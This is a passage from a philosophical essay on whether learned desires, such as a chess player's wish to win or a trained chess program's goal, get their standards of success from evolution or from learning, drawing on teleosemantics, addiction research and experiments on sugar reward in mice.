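- If it is supposed to make people pursue whatever goals they adopt, her desire may have no particular further function beyond winning.

All three accounts make winning one of the desire's functions, but they disagree about what winning is for. Now that the sweets have stopped, her desire may fulfill its whole function on the third account but only part of it on the first. A mistaken bee dance has a similar ambiguity. If the nectar is southeast but the bee dances the pattern for southwest, the pattern is supposed to send bees southwest, while the mechanism that produces the dance is supposed to send them to the nectar.

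Millikan accepts some vagueness of this kind. She says in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) that it is often unclear what natural selection or learning has selected for, but that the uncertainty is local and usually stays within narrow limits. In *Biofunctions*, she gives the example of fruit flies that evolve thicker skins after many generations in great heat. The skins would also protect them from cold. She says the skins' function is insulation, because they work the same way in both conditions and we should describe functions as generally as their way of working allows. This rule would help with the player only if we knew how people form desires, and we still largely don't.

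*Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* offers a more drastic solution, arguing that a trait's distant effects are never functions, only benefits that normally follow when the trait does its job. This would remove sugar and descendants from the list, but it could also remove the desire's function. On Roloff's definition, the desire has a function only because the mechanism has functions beyond producing the desire, so if producing the desire is the mechanism's only function, the desire has no function to inherit.

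### Desires that are new in history

Critics have long objected that theories like Millikan's cannot explain thoughts about new things. Garson and Papineau set out this problem of novel contents in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. If content depends on functions and functions depend on natural selection, we can explain how an owl represents voles, but not how a person represents traffic lights or television celebrities. Chess raises the same problem.

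Part of Millikan's answer is that representations belong to systems. When a bee turns its dance by some angle, the direction it indicates turns by the same angle. This rule explains why past dances led bees to nectar, and it also covers angles at which no bee has danced. Kingsbury imagines being the first person to believe that play-dough is stuck to her computer mouse. This belief is systematically related to other beliefs about play-dough, computer mice and things sticking to each other, so the rule that made earlier beliefs useful also determines what this one is about.

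The same holds for desires. The rule even covers the desire for the rain to stop, although that desire never helps to stop it. If the player can think about winning and about chess, the rule can also give her a desire to win at chess.

However, this assumes she already has the concept of chess. Garson objected in a 2019 book that varying the parts of a bee dance produces new messages about nectar but will never produce one about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit of bee dances, not of derived functions. People may have a mechanism whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracy.

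This shows that Millikan's theory allows new contents. It doesn't show that people have such a mechanism, and Roloff says only that this is plausible. The reply also changes the evolved-source claim, because the player's desire would now depend on at least two evolved mechanisms, one that gave her the concept of chess and one that made her want to win at it. Schroeder similarly held that desires get their content from the same capacities as beliefs. Defenders of the evolved-source claim should therefore attribute the standard to evolved mechanisms in general, not to the reward system alone.

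With that change, the theory explains something the evidence on goals left open: how an evolved capacity could set a standard for a goal that did not evolve. Evolution provided a rule, and the log and the aunt provided what the rule applied to, so evolution did not have to select the chameleon's brown or chess. Once both the rule and what it applies to are in place, there can be a fact about whether the result succeeds.

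However, the theory does not justify the word "only" in the evolved-source claim. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, a reply to Millikan, accepts that intentions plausibly have biological functions but denies that they are purposeful only because of those functions. The same objection applies to desires. Even if the player's desire inherits a standard from evolved mechanisms, it may also have a standard from another source.

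### Is inheritance an extra theory?

Garson also complained that derived functions are an ad hoc addition, brought in because the core theory can't give functions to new things. Roloff answers that they are only redescriptions of direct functions. Millikan gives the example of an adding machine. When it is given 7 and 3, its function is to return 10, and when it is given 59 and 79, its function is to return 138. Both are the same function of returning the sum, with the numbers filled in. In Roloff's view, saying that the player's desire is supposed to bring about wins likewise describes what her evolved mechanisms are supposed to do, with the facts about her childhood filled in.

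Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, argues that this can't be right, because someone could accept all of the following without contradiction:

1. The chameleon's brain structures have the function of camouflaging it.
2. They have normally done this by producing patterns that match the background.
3. The present pattern has no function.

If the pattern's function were just the mechanism's function redescribed, the third statement would contradict the other two. Capraru concludes that derived functions need a separate clause and that Millikan describes two kinds of function without explaining what unites them. Millikan does call her own short definition "disjunctive" in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, meaning that it joins alternatives with "or".

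Roloff replies that direct and derived functions belong together because both depend on a history of selection, and in any given case on the same history. The brown pattern was not itself selected, so a theory should not treat it exactly as it treats the mechanism. Roloff's reply explains what the two kinds of function have in common, but it doesn't fully answer Capraru's argument. The redescription of the adding machine is still about the machine, whereas a derived function belongs to the product. To connect the two, Millikan needs the principle that when a mechanism works through a series of stages, each stage has the function of producing the next. She states this principle in *Biofunctions*, and it is plausible, but it is more than a redescription of the mechanism.

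Roloff mentions another account of bee dances that avoids this step. Dances of the same kind form a family, and natural selection has favoured the family because each dance sends bees in the direction that corresponds to its form. Under this general description, a new dance has a direct function. Desires might also form a family, which natural selection has favoured because desires tend to bring about what they represent. The player's desire would then have the direct function of bringing about whatever it represents, in her case winning.

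Capraru considers a similar proposal for the chameleon but rejects it because it fails for a pen. A pen may leave the factory decades before anyone uses it, so it has no match with its surroundings to reproduce. Roloff responds that some functions are relational and others, like a pen's, are not, and sees no problem with that.

The outcome of this argument matters little for human desires. Capraru proposes a single definition of function. Roughly, a thing's function is an effect that the explanation of the thing's origin makes normal for it, and that contributes to a state the thing's producer tends to reach and to return to after disturbances. But Capraru also holds that it is normal for people to fulfil their intentions because their ancestors normally survived by fulfilling theirs, so the player's standard would still come partly from evolution.

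### What the producer has to be

A derived function requires a producer that already has a function. Roloff notes that when a trait first appears by chance, it has no selected effects, so its products have no derived functions either. Suppose a mutation gave one of our ancestors the first brain that could adopt new goals. She decides to collect white shells, searches all day and finds none. If the new mechanism had no function yet, her search did not fail by any standard the theory provides. Under the same theory, a distant descendant with the same kind of brain could fail at the same search. Defenders can reply that the mutation would have modified older mechanisms that already had functions. Such a capacity probably did evolve that way, but then whether she failed depends on how much of the mechanism was old.

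The same requirement would apply to the chess program, but it isn't limited to living producers. Millikan explains that she used "biological" in a broad or metaphorical sense in the title of her 1984 book, and that she meant her definition to cover tools, customs and words as well as organs. The copying machine in her example has a relational function, and Roloff says the same of cameras and blood pressure gauges.

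The program's training procedure seems to have a function of this kind too. It is supposed to turn a program that moves at random into one that scores well under whatever scoring rule the engineers supply. Their table of 1, 0 and -1 supplies the rule, as the aunt's sweets did for the player, and the trained program then has the derived function of winning. The obvious source of the training procedure's own function is the engineers' intentions. If it does have a function, Millikan's theory counts the program's loss as a failure for the same reason as the player's. Since the player's standard is also inherited, a defender of step 5, the claim that a machine's goal has at most a borrowed standard, would have to add that a function inherited from an evolved mechanism belongs to the learner in a way that one inherited from a designed mechanism does not.

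## The case that learning creates functions of its own

The player's desire to win may have a function without inheriting it from anything. Hearts have a function because natural selection preserves some traits and eliminates others according to what they do, and learning does something similar within a single lifetime. If this kind of selection is what creates functions, learning can create them directly. Learned desires could then have a standard that evolution did not set, which would count against the evolved-source claim.

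### Lasting instead of reproducing

The traditional selected-effects theory gives direct functions only to things that belong to a line of copies. Hearts qualify because parents pass on the genes that build them. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, don't seem to qualify because they don't have offspring. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement. On his theory, a thing's function is whatever it did that helped it reproduce more or last longer than others in its population.

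Garson argues for this by considering why people accepted the traditional theory, which explains how a trait's function can be a reason the trait exists and how a trait can fail to perform its function. He thinks lasting longer explains both just as well. Suppose a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one, and so comes to use the piercing cry. Bringing the father explains why the baby now cries this way, and the cry fails if he doesn't come. Copying plays no part in this explanation, so Garson considers it arbitrary to require copying.

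### A rat with two synapses

Garson and Papineau illustrate the theory with a rat in a new environment, where the red things are food and the blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and each has a synapse onto a third neuron, which makes the rat eat. When the rat comes across a red thing, the red neuron's synapse becomes active, and the rat eats and gets food. The rat then comes across a blue thing, the blue neuron's synapse becomes active, and the rat tries to eat but gets no food. So its brain keeps the red neuron's synapse and eliminates the blue neuron's.

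On their theory, the red synapse now has the function of making the rat eat, because it made the rat eat before and the brain kept it as a result. It did not have this function before the rat's first red meal, and it can have it now even if the rat's ancestors never saw anything like these red things.

Garson and Papineau work out what activity in the synapse represents by asking what has to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed. Eating succeeds only if the thing is edible, so the activity represents that something edible is there. If an experimenter puts a red plastic block in front of the rat, the synapse becomes active and the representation is false. Karen Neander would say that the activity represents that something red is there, in which case the block causes no error. On either view, the rat has gained a representation by learning.

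However, the step from eating to "edible" relies on another function. Garson and Papineau assume that eating has the function of getting nutritious things into the rat, and eating presumably got that function from natural selection. Learning would then connect red things to eating, but the standard for eating would still come from evolution. Garson and Papineau could avoid this result by appealing to the synapse's own history. The brain kept the synapse because eating red things brought food, so getting food can be one of the synapse's learned functions.

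The example is much simpler than a real brain, but Garson and Papineau think something similar happens when animals learn from the results of their behaviour. On one plausible account, dopamine spreads widely after an unexpected reward and strengthens only the synapses that were active in producing the rewarded behaviour. The same reasoning can apply to a long pathway or a large group of synapses.

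The argument does not apply to all learning. When a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, neurons that are active together become connected, whether or not the connection does anything useful. Garson and Papineau accept that such a connection has only a derived function, inherited from the evolved mechanism that formed it.

Some desires may form in the same way. Parkinson's rats came to want a visual cue after it had appeared with sugar water, and the player may have come to want wins because they came with sweets. Selection could still have played a part later. If her desire led her to practise, and the resulting wins and praise strengthened it at the expense of other interests, she would have kept it partly because of its effects. But the fact that she learned the desire does not show that this happened.

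### Rocks, tomatoes and the need for competition

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that a trait does not have a function just because it helps something last longer. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach sooner than the hard ones, so the hard rocks remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting waves. Kingsbury says the sea only sorts the rocks. Selection requires repeated rounds in which the survivors leave copies that inherit whatever made them successful. Anyone who says learning is selection therefore has to say what learning copies.

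This is difficult even in a case that looks favourable. She imagines a gardener who spends five years learning to grow good tomatoes. He tries one variety in untreated soil, then in more acidic soil, and then in acidic soil with added nutrients. Each hypothesis is a modified version of an earlier one that did fairly well, so the hypotheses seem to form a family line. But once he finds a hypothesis that works, he believes it and stops modifying it, so the best hypothesis leaves no descendants, just like the ones he abandoned.

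Kingsbury mainly objects to the idea that people acquire beliefs by selection. She allows that a pigeon may well learn to peck a button for food by selection, since its successful pecks lead to more pecks. Her objection therefore applies less to the rat than to much of human learning. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France has usually not tried out other beliefs about the capital first. People may also acquire some desires without trying alternatives. The children who began to value plastic discs after watching others receive them had not tried valuing several things to see which worked best.

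Garson and Papineau reply that something can have a function without being a copy, and they offer other reasons for denying that a rock's hardness has one. How quickly one rock on the beach wears away makes no difference to the others, whereas synapses can compete. Selection among nerve cells can also build on earlier results. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches and compete for further places. But Garson and Papineau's reply depends mostly on competition, because they hesitate to require that selection build on earlier results. The dark wings of peppered moths seem to have the function of camouflage even though they may have spread in a single simple step.

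Critics responded with a modified example, in which waves grind a pile of rocks together, or a machine shakes them in a container, and the hard rocks help to destroy the soft ones. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson accepts that his earlier definition did not exclude such cases. He now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, because if one eats it the other can't. The rocks do not meet it, because although they damage one another, they do not use anything that another rock needs.

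The new definition excludes the rocks, but the original rat may not satisfy it either. Its brain eliminates the blue synapse because eating blue things brought no food. As the example is described, this would have happened even without a red synapse. To make the synapses competitors, Garson and Papineau would have to add that both synapses need something in short supply, such as space on the neuron they share. This is a reasonable assumption about many real synapses. At birth, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre in a rat, but only one connection remains a few weeks later.

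It is also hard to say where a population of neurons ends. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, points out that a neuron's survival depends on the survival of its animal, which competes with other animals, so the neuron competes indirectly with their neurons. If all these neurons belong to one population, comparing a neuron with its neighbour no longer explains why it survived. Roloff made this objection before Garson's revision, but it may still apply, because food is a common resource for animals and, indirectly, for their neurons. The requirement that members be of the same type is also disputed, since *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that it fails.

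The problem is worse for networks trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the network's score and then adjusts all the connections together. If Garson's theory applies to the chess program, the program's connections have the function of producing winning moves, and they got this function from training rather than from the engineers' intentions. But training usually eliminates no connections, and there need not be a rival network that this one outlasts. The other strengths a connection might have had can't be its competitors, because they never existed. The best candidates for a population may be the program's tendencies to make different moves in the same position. Their probabilities add up to 1, so making one move more likely makes others less likely. This resembles competition for a common resource, but it is unclear whether a share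 of probability is a resource in Garson's sense, or whether connections deep in the network could get their functions from these tendencies.

### Shea's alternative

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids the problem by not requiring a population. He thinks Wright's original account of functions is too broad. For example, it would give a function to a small rock that stays in place on a riverbed because it holds up a larger rock. Shea doubts that any single condition would exclude all such cases, so he lists the natural processes that can create the kind of functions he needs: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's own survival.

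One of his examples is a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The child's clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever natural selection favoured. He also imagines two monkeys that form by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At first, neither is getting anything right or wrong. After a while, getting grapes has helped keep the first monkey alive and reinforced the way it reaches, so if it now misses a grape, it has failed. The other monkey's way of reaching has had no such effect. Neither monkey has any evolutionary history, so the difference must come from what has happened since they formed.

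Shea defends including learning on the list, but not the man gripping the electric pole, on the grounds that the listed processes tend to occur together with the other conditions Tan took from him: success in varied circumstances and internal states that carry useful information. When all of these are present, we can better explain an animal's behavior by describing it as representing things correctly or incorrectly. This is a good reason to group learning with natural selection, but it leaves room for evolution to play a background role. Shea thinks that if nature had contained only marginal cases, where these processes do not occur together, representation would probably not have been an important explanatory idea. Evolution may therefore help make the idea useful without giving each learned state its content.

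Shea's theory also doesn't apply directly to the player, because he sets beliefs and desires aside to focus on simpler processes, such as those that guide a reaching hand. Extending it to her gives an awkward result, because if the child's clapping is for the smile that reinforced it, the player's winning at seven would have been for sweets. Her desire would not have been for wins until winning itself, rather than something that came with it, had started to reinforce her play. Millikan's theory avoids this delay because, if desires have the function of getting themselves fulfilled, the player's desire had the function of bringing about wins as soon as she had it.

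### Addictive drugs as a test

Garson and Papineau admit that in ordinary cases it is hard to tell whether a learned function comes from learning or from evolution. The rat's learning mechanism evolved to produce useful behaviour, so the red synapse would inherit much the same function even if learning could not create one. To separate the two theories, they propose addiction as a case in which learning produces something that its evolved mechanism was not supposed to produce.

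Normally, dopamine strengthens the synapses behind behaviour that has led to a biological reward such as food. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine cause a large release of dopamine without any such reward, so the brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to the drug. Garson and Papineau describe this as a "rogue" selection mechanism, a by-product of the normal one. They find it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting the drug. They argue that evolution did not confer this function, because the normal mechanism is supposed to produce behaviour that leads to biological rewards.

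Roloff replies that the behaviour still has a derived function, because the process behind it only has to be roughly like the one that worked in the past. In addiction, dopamine strengthens synapses in the usual way, and only the cause of its release is abnormal. Roloff compares this to a coffee machine that has run out of coffee, which isn't broken but lacks something it needs from outside. He adds that his reply leaves open whether learning can also create functions.

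Roloff gives a good reason to think that drug-seeking inherits some function, but it's less clear which one. The possibilities give different verdicts on someone who goes looking for cocaine:

| What the drug-seeking is for | The person finds cocaine | The person finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the drug, a function created by learning | Success | Failure |
| Getting a biological reward, an inherited function | Failure | Failure |
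| Getting whatever led to the release of dopamine, an inherited function | Success | Failure |

Millikan's chameleon example suggests the second row. Suppose green light shines on a brown log and the chameleon turns green by mistake. The green skin still has the inherited function of hiding the animal, but it fails to hide it. By the same reasoning, drug-seeking would have the function of getting a biological reward, and it would fail even when it led to cocaine. But then the theory can't explain why finding cocaine seems to be a success and coming home without it a failure.

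Roloff describes the strengthened synapses as adapted to the drug-taking that reinforced them, which fits the third row better. This gives the expected verdict, but it requires the evolved mechanism to have the function of repeating whatever releases dopamine. Natural selection presumably favoured the mechanism because the things that released dopamine were usually good for our ancestors. If benefiting them is part of its function, cocaine doesn't meet the standard. If it isn't, evolution supplied only a general rule to repeat whatever releases dopamine, and the history of drug use explains why this particular behaviour is for getting cocaine.

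A person addicted to cocaine may also have an explicit desire for it. On Millikan's theory, finding cocaine would satisfy this desire even though the drug is harmful. Human addiction therefore doesn't show that only learning can supply the right standard. It is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that what a learned behaviour is for can differ from the benefits its learning mechanism evolved to provide.

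The case also can't show that learning would create functions without any evolved mechanism, because the rogue mechanism uses the same neurons and dopamine as the normal one. Garson and Papineau suggest that the rogue mechanism also operates in everyday life. The normal mechanism selects behaviour that brings rewards, while the rogue one selects behaviour that releases dopamine. The same behaviour usually does both, so the difference shows only when something like a drug causes one without the other.

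If evolution and learning both create functions, a brain system can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. When it makes someone seek cocaine and neglect food, it may be doing what learning selected it to do but failing to do what evolution selected it to do. Some critics see this conflict as a reason to reject the generalised theory. Garson replies that the traditional theory allows similar conflicts. Among water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups opposes it. A conflict between functions seems to describe addiction accurately, rather than reveal a defect in the theory.

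### Rats that stimulate their own brains

In 1954 the neuroscientists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains with electricity. Later research, cited by Garson and Papineau, found that stimulating dopamine neurons in the midbrain is enough to produce this behaviour. Shea holds that a rat that learns to press a lever for such stimulation gains a new function, even though the behaviour is an evolutionary disadvantage.

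Suppose the wire breaks and the rat keeps pressing. The rat presses the lever because doing so used to deliver the current. It no longer does, so the behaviour has failed. The failure can't be that the rat gets no food or water, because it got neither while the wire was intact. Roloff could again say that the evolved mechanism has the function of repeating whatever reinforces behaviour. But Millikan's rule that desires are for their own fulfilment may not help, since a habit of pressing a lever need not involve a desire for the current.

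The electrode experiment also bears on step 5, the claim that a machine's goal has at most a borrowed standard. The experimenters, not the rat or its ancestors, decided that pressing the lever would deliver current. If the behaviour still has a standard of its own because of what the rat learned, a program's goal can't lack one merely because people chose its reward. A defender of step 5 can answer that the experimenters only exploited a reward system the rat already had, and that without it the current would not have been a reward.

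### Where the feedback comes from

The defender's answer raises a problem for all accounts on which learning creates functions. Learning keeps or drops a behaviour depending on the feedback the behaviour brings, but something has to make that feedback reinforcing. If evolution did that, then evolution, rather than learning, may have set the standard.

Shea separates the question of why people learned a behaviour from the question of why the feedback reinforced it. People in one experiment learned to touch a small target on a screen because doing so earned points. Shea thinks the points earned by earlier touches are enough to explain why they now touch that spot. We can then ask why points reinforce behaviour, but the answer need not be part of the original explanation. He adds that money becomes reinforcing partly through its connection with things like social approval, which have a more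 direct evolutionary explanation. Evolution is therefore part of the causal history, but it doesn't follow that it sets the standard.

Sexual selection shows that a trait can have a function even if the preference that selected it has none. If impressive tails spread among peacocks because peahens chose males that had them, the tails have the function of attracting peahens. This is true whether the peahens' taste was itself useful or a side effect of how their eyes work. In the same way, the red synapse can have the function of getting food because food led the rat's brain to keep it, whatever made food rewarding in the first place.

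Defenders of the evolved-source claim can object that peahens' choices affect which genes reach the next generation, so the tail still gets its function from natural selection, whereas nothing reproduces inside the rat's brain. They may say that if the rat's reward system isn't supposed to favour food, the brain has simply kept one synapse and lost another, much as the current kept the man's hand on the pole. But natural selection isn't supposed to favour anything either. Hearts have a function even though nothing made survival and reproduction the correct test for them. If natural selection can create a standard without having a purpose, defenders need to explain why learning can't.

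They might say that natural selection compares alternatives, but learning often does this too. The rat tried both red things and blue things, whereas the man's grip on the pole was not selected from several grips. This difference is a better reason to exclude the grip than its lack of an evolutionary history, although it again raises the problem of which alternatives belong to the same population.

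There is still a strong case that evolution provides a standard for the reward system itself, which learning from reward can't easily do. If drug-seeking is for getting cocaine, a brain that has learned to seek cocaine has learned successfully. We need a standard for the reward system to say that something has nevertheless gone wrong with the brain's rewards.

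## What the evolved reward system is for and whether evolution is the last link

Sweetness is a good test of what that standard might be. Nobody has to learn to like sugar, which is why the aunt's sweets worked on the player. If natural selection gave any reward a function, it presumably gave one to this one. Suppose the player enjoys a can of diet cola. The drink is sweet, but it contains no sugar, gives her no energy from sugar and doesn't improve her chances of having children. Whether her reward system has made a mistake depends on which of these things the enjoyment of sweetness is for.

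### Too many functions for one taste

Neander's example of a gene in antelopes shows why the selected-effects theory doesn't settle what the reward system is for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the gene changed the shape of the antelopes' haemoglobin. Their blood then took up more oxygen, so they could graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer, and they became healthier and had more young. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so selection favoured it for all of them. A liking for sweetness has a similar chain of effects, from sweet taste to sugar, energy and children. Diet cola provides the sweet taste but none of the later benefits.

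Fodor raised a different difficulty, about features that occur together. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and we can suppose that all such things in its pond are flies. If snapping at flies helped its ancestors, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that the history of selection can't make the frog's brain a detector of one rather than the other. The standard reply is that selection favours a trait for a feature only if that feature made a difference. Selection favoured hearts for their pumping, for example, and not for their thumping. Similarly, sugar fed our ancestors, while sweetness by itself did not. However, this reply works only when one of the features made no difference. In Neander's chain they all made a difference, because our ancestors got the sugar by going after the sweetness.

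Theories of content try to solve the problem by giving one part of the chain a special role. Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the signal from its eyes, and this system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. Millikan therefore holds that the signal means frog food. If we apply her theory to taste, the users include the systems that keep an animal eating. These systems helped our ancestors when sweet food was nourishing, so the sweet signal means roughly that there is nourishing food in the mouth. Diet cola sets off a false signal, as a plastic bead would for the frog.

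Papineau, who holds that a desire is satisfied when it does its biological job, may have to give a similar verdict. If the job of a craving for something sweet is to get sugar into the body, diet cola does not satisfy it, however pleasant the drink is. That verdict is odd when the person asked for diet cola and got it. Kingsbury, following Millikan, reached the opposite verdict on sugar-free sweets, because she looked at the desire's role in reasoning and action. The taste signal could therefore be false even when the desire is satisfied.

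Neander starts from the system that produces the signal, and on her theory a sensory system can have the function of responding to something only if that thing can affect it. The frog's eye can't detect nutrients, so its signal is about something small, dark and moving. The tongue can't detect calories either, and sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, activates the same receptors as sugar. This suggests that the tongue's sweetness signal is correct about diet cola, and that the nourishment in ancestral fruit only helps explain why the receptors evolved. But sugar molecules do affect the receptors, so someone could accept Neander's approach and still argue that the receptors' function is to respond to sugar. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) describes sweeteners as triggering receptors whose proper function is to respond to digestible sugars.

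The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that shows what this means for wants. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

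The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. It is a better reason, but it needn't be the kimu's reason, since they may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski's description fits their behaviour better. If he is right, an animal need not want the benefit that explains why its reward evolved.

### What the tongue and the gut respond to

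Mice that cannot taste sweetness still prefer sugar water, which complicates the diet cola case because we tend to think of the pleasure of sugar as a matter of taste. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) gave mice that lacked the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness a choice between plain water and water with sucrose (table sugar). The mice preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. In Duke Chronicle's *Study low cal foods may induce hunger* (2008), de Araujo reported that they drank from the bottle associated with sucrose more than 80 percent of the time.

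When the researchers repeated the test with sucralose, ordinary mice preferred it to water but sweet-blind mice did not. The sweet-blind mice had therefore not been responding to a leftover sense of sweetness in the earlier test. Drinking sucrose also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry.

In a later experiment, reported in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that could not taste sweetness got sucrose on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups later chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 percent of the time. A third group, which lacked one type of neuron in the hypothalamus, chose it 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

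Part of the signal comes from the gut. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, studied sensor cells in the lining of the small intestine that connect to the vagus nerve, which runs to the brain. They engineered mice in which green light silences these cells, and delivered the light through a flexible optical fibre in the gut. The mice had already learned to prefer sucrose to the sweetener sucralose. When they could choose between the two for an hour, sucrose made up 58.9 percent of what the eight mice with silenced cells drank, compared with 90.8 percent for five control mice under the same light. Silencing the cells did not change how much the mice drank in total.

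In four other mice, blocking the chemical messenger glutamate in the gut reduced the preference for sucrose from 82.4 to 44.0 percent. The groups were small, but Buchanan and colleagues also got mice to drink more sucralose by using light to activate the sensor cells each time the mice drank it.

The gut, like the tongue, can be fooled about energy. *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) compared sugar with the sweetener acesulfame K. The review *Learning of food preferences* reports that mice at first drank similar amounts of glucose and the sweetener, but strongly preferred glucose by the end of 48 hours. Mice developed a similar preference for MDG, a molecule so like glucose that the gut absorbs it in the same way, although the body can't use it for energy. Tan and colleagues concluded that the system recognises the sugar molecule itself and not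 its calories. Buchanan's recordings fit this conclusion, since fructose produced no response in the vagus nerve even though it contains calories.

*Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* describes another experiment, which complicates this conclusion. Mice much preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to flavours paired with infusions of MDG. Glucose also raised dopamine when infused into the vein that leads from the gut to the liver, whereas MDG did not. The results may be compatible, because one experiment compared MDG with a sweetener and the other compared it with real glucose. Perhaps the gut responds to the shape of the molecule and the body adds a further signal when it can use the sugar.

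These experiments show what the reward system responds to, which isn't the same as what it is for. On Neander's theory, a signal's content depends mainly on what the system responds to, so the tongue's signal and the gut's signal would have different contents, and neither would be about energy. On Millikan's theory, both could still be about nourishment, and MDG would produce a false signal in the gut, as sucralose does on the tongue. The evidence counts against treating "the reward for sweetness" as one thing with one function. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing the gut's pathway to the brain stops mice from learning to prefer sugar but leaves their inborn attraction to sweetness intact.

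### Taste as a first guess

Dayan (2022), in *Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains why an animal might have both signals. Digestion takes too long to teach an animal which food was worth eating, so taste supplies an early estimate. Dayan adds this estimate, φ, to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward from nutrition, and φ is high while the animal is waiting for the nutrition that a sweet taste has led it to expect. Suppose a very sweet drink raises φ from 0 to 2, giving the animal a boost of 2 at the first sip. When digestion is over, φ falls back to 0, which takes 2 away. If nutrition worth 2 has arrived, it cancels this loss. If no nutrition has arrived, the boost and the loss add up to zero, and the animal eventually learns that the drink is worth nothing.

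In Dayan's simulation, a sweet flavour without nutrition gained value quickly and then lost all of it. A nutritious flavour that wasn't sweet gained value slowly but ended with a high value. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment on animals. Many people keep enjoying diet cola for years, which the simulation doesn't predict, although caffeine may give them another reason to drink it.

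If Dayan is right, we have reason to call the sweetener's signal a mistake without having to choose between Millikan and Neander, because the animal's own learning treats sweetness as an estimate and corrects it. But Dayan also suggests that the reading from the gut may be an estimate too, perhaps of something like how long the animal can expect to live. In that version, the formula contains no final reward, only estimates that evolution has built in. Correcting one signal by another would show that they disagree, but we would still need to know what the more trusted signal is an estimate of.

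### The best reward need not be fitness

Evolutionary fitness seems the obvious candidate, since an animal that learned directly from its reproductive success would have no use for estimates. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show why such an animal could do badly. They define the optimal reward function for a learner by a kind of competition:

1. Choose a learner, a range of environments and a measure of fitness.
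2. Give the learner a candidate reward function and let it live out its life in environments drawn from that range.
3. Record its average fitness, and repeat with other candidates.
4. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness.

The learner never sees its fitness score. It learns only from reward, and fitness determines which reward function wins.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners varied between environments. The animal gained a point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry, and hunger returned one step after a meal. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a one in ten chance of returning at each step.

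Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower when the animal was thirsty, although thirst didn't affect fitness directly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some animals found water so rewarding that they didn't eat often enough.

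The animal's learning method could have discovered the use of water from the reward for food given unlimited time, but a separate penalty for thirst helped because life was short. The reward function encoded that water matters, which was true in every environment, and each animal had to learn where its own water was.

In a second experiment, an animal had to open a box and eat the food inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Animals with this reward opened boxes during the long period when doing so was useless, which an observer would probably have called curiosity, and they were ready when food appeared.

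The same reasoning suggests why people want food and company rather than copies of their genes. Someone whose only reward was the birth of a grandchild would have almost nothing to learn from for decades, and nobody can taste or feel how many copies of a gene exist. Food satisfies within hours and a friend's welcome within seconds. The simulations didn't include company, so this extends the framework beyond its results. They also show only that the best reward can differ from fitness, not that it always does. Natural selection doesn't search exhaustively through reward functions, so human rewards may not be the best possible.

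Spurrett asks more generally why animals have preferences at all. He defines preferences as states that rank the available actions by expected value. They need not be conscious and are simpler than desires. He answers that they help an animal use its body efficiently. A thirsty animal that sees a predator beside a watering hole has to weigh the water against the danger, the effort and the other things it could be doing. Ranking all these on a single scale is one way to choose. Spurrett adds that the goals preferences serve, such as survival and reproduction, generally aren't represented in the animal. An animal can therefore have preferences because they promote reproduction without having any preference about reproduction.

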